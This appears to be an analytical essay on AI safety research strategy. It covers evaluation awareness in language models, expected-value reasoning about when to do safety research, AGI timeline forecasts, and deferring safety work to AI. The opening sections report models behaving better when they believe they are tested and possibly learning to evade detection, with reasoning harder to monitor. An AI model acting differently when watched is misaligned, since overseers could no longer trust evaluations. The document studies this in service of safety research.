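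A test can also become uninformative if the model recognises it as a test, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. They often look for it with a probe, a simple calculation on the network's internal activations used to separate test prompts from ordinary requests. The probe is usually scored by the chance that it ranks a random test prompt above a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A high score shows that the activations contain information about whether a prompt is a test, but not that the model uses that information.

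In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025), Chaudhary and colleagues applied such probes to 15 models ranging from 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. They reported that awareness increased with size as a power law, and proposed using this to forecast the behaviour of larger models. But they left the Qwen family out of the main analysis because it didn't show the expected increase and they suspected its training data had included some of the tests. Excluding it made the trend look more universal than it was.

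Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, tested 11 models, including six sizes of Qwen 2.5. In Qwen, the probe's score rose to 0.79 at 3 billion parameters, fell to 0.69 at 7 billion, and rose again to 0.75 at 14 billion. In the Gemma 2 family, it fell steadily from 0.76 at 2 billion to 0.59 at 27 billion. Manek looked for signs that Qwen had memorised the test questions and found none, though this doesn't rule out more general familiarity with AI testing.

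The models' answers didn't always match what the probes found. When Manek asked the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model whether prompts came from tests, it was right only 47.5% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, even though that model had the best probe score in its family. A developer who relied on a model's own answers could underestimate how much information the model had. These results are a good reason not to extrapolate a simple law from small models to much larger ones. They don't show that the strongest models are unaware of tests, since Manek's largest model had only 32 billion parameters.

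Larger models may also recognise tests differently. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, found that smaller models mostly responded to a prompt's format, while larger ones often reasoned about its context. Cleaning up the format might therefore make a test convincing to a small model but help much less with a large one. Singh and Chaudhary did better by also changing the model's internal activations, after which about 71% of 200 prompts that had strongly triggered awareness no longer did. Their models were small too, so this remedy may also work less well on larger ones.

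Training can also make models more aware of being tested. In 2025, researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI models to avoid covert misbehaviour and found that the models then reasoned more often about whether they were being tested. They also found that models misbehaved less when they believed they were in a test, so some of the improvement in their scores may have come from recognising the test. The same could happen with other safety training. Here the measurement became less reliable after a change in training, without anyone building a more capable model.

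This makes Astra's perfect score on OpenAI's test harder to interpret. When METR evaluated Sol in June, it saw the model reason extensively about its test environment. METR found it reassuring that Sol's bad behaviour was so obvious, because OpenAI had detected it and would probably detect something worse. It also warned that it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to avoid detection. Astra did misbehave much less on OpenAI's test, but in a simulation using more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, a smaller improvement. The published results don't show whether Astra recognised the specially built test or its training was particularly good at preventing the behaviour that the test covers.

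OpenAI found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's, but Astra's greater strength might not be the only reason. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, describes reports that Astra also has a new architecture.

### When to prefer theory

A group can choose between experiments on current models and theoretical work by estimating how likely the experimental findings are to carry over to the system that matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that experiments are worth 8 if their findings carry over and 1 if they don't. Theory is worth 5 if the findings don't carry over, but only 3 if they do, because the experiments have then already solved much of the problem.

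If *f* is the chance that findings from present experiments fail to carry over, the expected value is 8 − 7*f* for experiments and 3 + 2*f* for theory. Theory has the higher expected value only when *f* is greater than 5/9, or about 56%. A group that put *f* at 50% would still be right to fund experiments, because their expected value would be 4.5, against 4 for theory.

This assumes that failed experiments are of little use but harmless. If they lead developers to trust an unsafe system, the payoff could be negative. With a payoff of −4 instead of 1, theory has the higher expected payoff when *f* is above 5/14, or about 36%. A group should therefore demand better evidence that findings will carry over when a failure would be hard to notice.

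Finding out whether results carry over can also be valuable. With the original payoffs and *f* at 50%, a group that knew the answer beforehand could expect a payoff of 6.5, 2 more than it would get from experiments. Testing a method on models of several sizes won't give the group certainty, but it might provide some of that benefit.

The better choice can also depend on how far ahead the systems are, even if there is no sharp point at which findings stop carrying over. Suppose a method that works on one generation of models always has a 90% chance of working on the next, and never works again once it fails. The chance that it has failed is 52% after seven generations and 57% after eight, so theory becomes the better choice for systems at least eight generations ahead. If the chance is only 70% per generation, theory is better from the third. The group doesn't need to know which generation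 will be the first AGI in either case.

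## Whether research can be scheduled without knowing when AGI arrives

A research group that has decided what to study must still decide how much work to do now, how long its projects may run, and what to leave to later researchers or to AI. Knowing the year AGI will arrive might help with these decisions, but the group only needs a rough idea of how likely some deadline is to fall before its results are ready.

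Suppose the group can fund one of two projects, with invented values. A one-year project is worth 3 and is sure to finish in time. A five-year project is worth 10, but only if it finishes before the deadline. If *q* is the chance of that, the long project has an expected value of 10*q*, so it is the better choice when *q* is above 0.3. Someone who puts *q* at 40% and someone who puts it at 90% should therefore fund the same project, even though their forecasts differ widely. If the chance of the deadline arriving in a given year, assuming it hasn't already, is the same every year, the long project is the better choice as long as that chance is below about 21%.

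The threshold depends on what else the group could do. If the long project produced something worth 2 even when the deadline interrupted it, it would be the better choice whenever *q* was above 12.5%. This is a good reason to plan long projects to produce usable results along the way. For a similar reason, Google DeepMind's researchers favour methods that developers can adopt quickly. But a group that finishes the short project has four years left. If it could use them for work worth another 4 when the deadline is late, the long project would be better only if *q* was above 50%.

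The calculation makes sense only if the group specifies a deadline, which need not be the arrival of AGI. A method for supervising AI researchers has to be ready by the time developers start to rely on AI researchers. Better screening of people who order dangerous biological materials has to be ready by the time a model can help them make a weapon. Each of these events has its own *q*. Most such deadlines could pass before AI meets a demanding definition of AGI, so for planning it may be more useful to know roughly when these abilities will arrive, in what order and how far apart, than to know when AGI will arrive.

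### Working now or later

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord set out the main considerations in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). His argument for waiting is that people are nearsighted about the future. Someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer may discover that the danger lay elsewhere, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Later researchers will also know more and have better tools. Ord therefore thought that research on a specific risk could easily be worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as later.

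Some work is worth more when people do it early. Changing a field's direction, improving skills and recruiting people all have longer to produce results, and Ord thought an hour spent building a movement might produce a hundred hours of work later. Research can also have what he calls serial depth, where each stage has to wait for the one before it, like the storeys of a skyscraper, so hiring more people at the end doesn't help much. He was least sure about serial depth, because the business examples he knew of suggested starting only a couple of years ahead.

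He concluded that people should mostly build the field first and leave specialist research until later, apart from early research that would guide or attract other work. But in 2014, based on a survey of experts, he expected to have 25 to 35 years. A field that grows by 20% a year becomes about 95 times as large in 25 years, but only 2.5 times as large in five. A group that expects its deadline within five years should therefore give much less weight to growing the field. It also has less reason to worry about nearsightedness, since the systems that matter will probably resemble the ones it can already study.

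In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) gave a reason to do more direct research early, and Ord accepted this reason in a note added to his essay. If AI arrives soon, few people will have had time to work on its safety, so one more researcher makes a larger difference. Cotton-Barratt assumed that the chance of solving the problem rises with the logarithm of all the work done on it. An extra unit of work aimed at a scenario is then worth *pn*/*r*, where *p* is the scenario's probability, *n* is how well work done today fits its safety problem, and *r* is the total work that problem will receive.

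He used colleagues' guesses to compare AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving in the 50 years after that. Their median guesses were that early AI was 0.22 times as likely as later AI, that present work would fit it 1.5 times as well, and that the later problem would receive 10 times as much work. Multiplying these makes work aimed at early AI about 3.3 times as valuable, even though they thought early AI much less likely.

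The ratio ranges from 0.12, using all the lowest guesses, to 153, using all the highest. In another of Cotton-Barratt's models, work done today attracts more work later, which makes preparing for late AI about 1.5 times as valuable. The figures are now old, but a group could still use the method with its own estimates. It would have to move the boundary between the early and late periods, because his early period runs until 2035 and includes most of today's urgent forecasts.

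Funders also have to choose between spending now and spending later. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* argues that they should probably spend more now. It names the FTX Foundation among the funders whose decisions would matter. FTX collapsed in November 2022, which shows that waiting also risks losing the money.

### Planning for a wide range of dates

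In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord argues that people should stop choosing between short and long timelines, because well-informed experts disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range of years. He forecasts when transformative AI will arrive, roughly defined as AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, but his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away.

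Ord gives an example similar to the five-year project, a book that takes about five years to have much influence. He puts the chance of transformative AI within that time at about 1 in 5, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. With *q* at 0.8, the long project is worth 8 and the short one 3. Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes 5 to 10 years to produce results, it would still be the best about half the time after allowing for the chance that transformative AI arrives first.

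He wants governments and universities to do more to prepare for AI arriving early. But he suspects that people who already work on AI safety may be planning mainly for that, and neglecting slow projects such as foundational research and new academic fields. He also warns against tailoring work too closely to the present, because the leading companies and the technology might both be different if transformative AI arrived in 2035.

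The leading objection in the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *Broad Timelines* was that most people should still concentrate on early AI. The commenter who raised it put the chance of fully automated AI research at about 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. They thought early scenarios were easier to prepare for because less will have changed. They also thought these scenarios were more dangerous, so help would matter more. Finally, they expected work aimed at early AI to be more useful if AI came late than work aimed at late AI would be if it came early.

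These probabilities alone don't favour the short project. With *q* at 50%, the long project in the example still has the higher expected value, at 5 compared with 3. The commenter's case depends on how much more good people can do in early scenarios. If the short project were worth 9 when the deadline came early and 3 when it came late, its expected value would be 6, compared with 5 for the long project. Ord partly agrees. He told Robert Wiblin in August that work on early scenarios is more concrete and more neglected, but he still wanted a balanced portfolio.

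Another commenter thought the field was preparing badly for early AI because it put too much into alignment and too little into gaining time. The deadline isn't fixed, and if a slowdown raised *q* from 0.2 to 0.4, the long project's expected value would rise from 2 to 4 and exceed the short project's.

### How much the forecasts depend on the event

In the LessWrong discussion of *Broad Timelines*, one commenter also criticised Ord's choice of milestone. Ord had suggested three rough signs that AI was transformative: it could take over if misaligned, it had made half of all people permanently unemployable, or it had doubled the rate of technological progress. The commenter thought the ability to take over might come years after the other two. Another replied that AI able to do all that would also be doing a vast amount of AI research, so superhuman AI would soon follow. The first commenter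 had imagined AI that could do most jobs but still lacked some important kind of thinking for several years, so the two disagreed about how long such jaggedness could last.

Ord admitted that his milestones were vague and could be reached at different times, but he knew of no precise one that would serve his purpose. He wants to know the date by which people must have had their effect on AI. A precise milestone, such as AI that can replace 99% of remote jobs, would need another forecast to connect it with that date. This is a fair defence of vague milestones for someone advising a whole field, but a group working on one problem can often be more specific.

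The AI Futures Project, which produced the *AI 2027* scenario, forecasts several events separately. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* defines an automated coder as AI that a leading company would keep using for programming even if that meant laying off all its human software engineers. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar test to research. A company has a superhuman AI researcher when it would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

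*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a June 2026 publication by the Forecasting Research Institute, counts an AI as AGI only if it outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Metaculus has one question about "weakly general" AI and a more demanding one about the first general AI system.

| Event | Forecaster | When forecast | Central estimate |
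|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | April 2026 | mid-2028 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | AI Futures Project | November 2026 | 2027 |
| Weakly general AI | Metaculus | July 2026 | August 2028 |
| First general AI system | Metaculus | July 2026 | October 2032 |
| Transformative AI | Ord | March 2026 | 2038 |
| AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | 2050 |

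The two Metaculus dates are four years apart, so the choice of definition matters a lot even when the forecasts come from the same source. The AI researcher comes before the coder in the table only because that forecast is newer. An AI that could replace every human researcher could presumably also write the code.

The forecasts also change quickly. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had become only slightly earlier. They had been using METR's time horizons to predict when the automated coder would arrive, but nobody knew which horizon would be long enough, or whether any would, so they now preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. In November, METR's findings on Anthropic tentatively attributed about 80% of the company's current acceleration to AI. Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved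 from about 2030 to 2027.

The new forecast could be right, but it depends heavily on one company's data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. A sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) complained that the report "is missing too much". Lifland and colleagues tried several methods, which mostly gave dates between February 2027 and mid-2028. But most of the methods started from METR's estimates or Anthropic's figures, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

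Lifland and colleagues also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. If that is the deadline, someone who accepts the 65% figure has at most 35% left for all later dates, so *q* for a five-year project would probably be below 0.3. Someone who accepts the 35% figure might still fund the project. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than that, or if it has no fallback if no such AI has arrived by the end of 2027.

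### Automated AI research as a deadline

Many plans now depend on automated AI research because it could lead to recursive self-improvement and so bring other deadlines forward. It could also supply a great deal of labour for safety research.

OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to The Indian Express, the company says it is making "strong progress" towards a system that can advance both deep learning and alignment. In September it announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached an earlier goal, an automated research intern. OpenAI defines this as a system that can do well-specified research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities.

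Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude "leads". The share was under 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August. Humans still supervise this work, so the index doesn't mean that 26% of research and development happens without people. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings behind the index.

METR's investigation is a partial outside check. The Indian Express reports that staff with access to Anthropic's best internal model said it made them, on average, about 12 times as productive. Yet the models' benchmark scores were improving only about 1.9 times as fast as before. Staff may be overestimating the help, or something else, such as computing power or good ideas, may be holding research back. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But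 in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

Anyone who uses "automated AI research" as a planning deadline has to specify how much automation it means. According to Mowshowitz, Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the acceleration threshold in its safety policy. OpenAI's target is 16 months away. A company could reach either the threshold or the target while people still made the most important decisions.

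### Leaving safety work to AI

If AI will soon be able to do years of safety research in a few months, it may seem wasteful for people to do that research slowly now. Ord's point about better tools was an early version of this argument. The argument has become more persuasive since Anthropic's agents found better ways to correct several well-defined kinds of bad behaviour than experienced researchers had proposed.

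Part of the argument holds if, as Cotton-Barratt assumes, the chance of success rises with the logarithm of total safety work. Suppose people will do 1 unit of work and AI will add 99 before the deadline. Another unit of human work raises the total from 100 to 101, which hardly changes the chance of success. If AI doesn't help in time, the same unit doubles the total, and the gain is about 70 times as large. A group that is 90% confident of AI's help should therefore still expect nearly 90% of the value of its extra work to come from the other 10% of cases, and should choose projects with those cases in mind.

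Deferring a particular task can still make sense. Suppose a result is worth 10 units and would take people effort worth 3 units to produce now, while AI could later produce it with almost no effort. Doing the work now gives a net value of 7, while waiting gives an expected value of 10 times the chance that AI produces a reliable result before anyone needs it. Waiting is therefore better only if that chance is above 70%.

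That chance depends on whether people can trust the AI. Lifland and colleagues say that companies aren't on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would be extremely dangerous. People therefore need methods for checking and controlling such a system before they hand the research over to it.

The same AI would also speed up the research that makes AI more capable. If both kinds of research became ten times as fast, safety researchers would get no more done before each advance in capability. Developers would have to give safety a larger share of the AI labour, or pause other work while safety research caught up. That labour might also be hard to use well, because mistakes in safety research can go unnoticed.

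AI might also be good at only some of the work. Ord told Wiblin that much depends on whether progress comes mainly from many small, testable improvements or from rare creative ideas. He thinks current models haven't shown they can produce such ideas. If he is right, AI could take over much of the engineering and leave people with the conceptual problems.

A university or nonprofit outside Anthropic that postponed its work might not have the models it needed later, because the ones that METR thinks are driving Anthropic's acceleration are unreleased. It could reasonably leave quick, easily checked experiments until better public models arrived. It would have less reason to postpone training new researchers or developing ways to check an AI's research, because both take time and will be needed by the time AI does the research.
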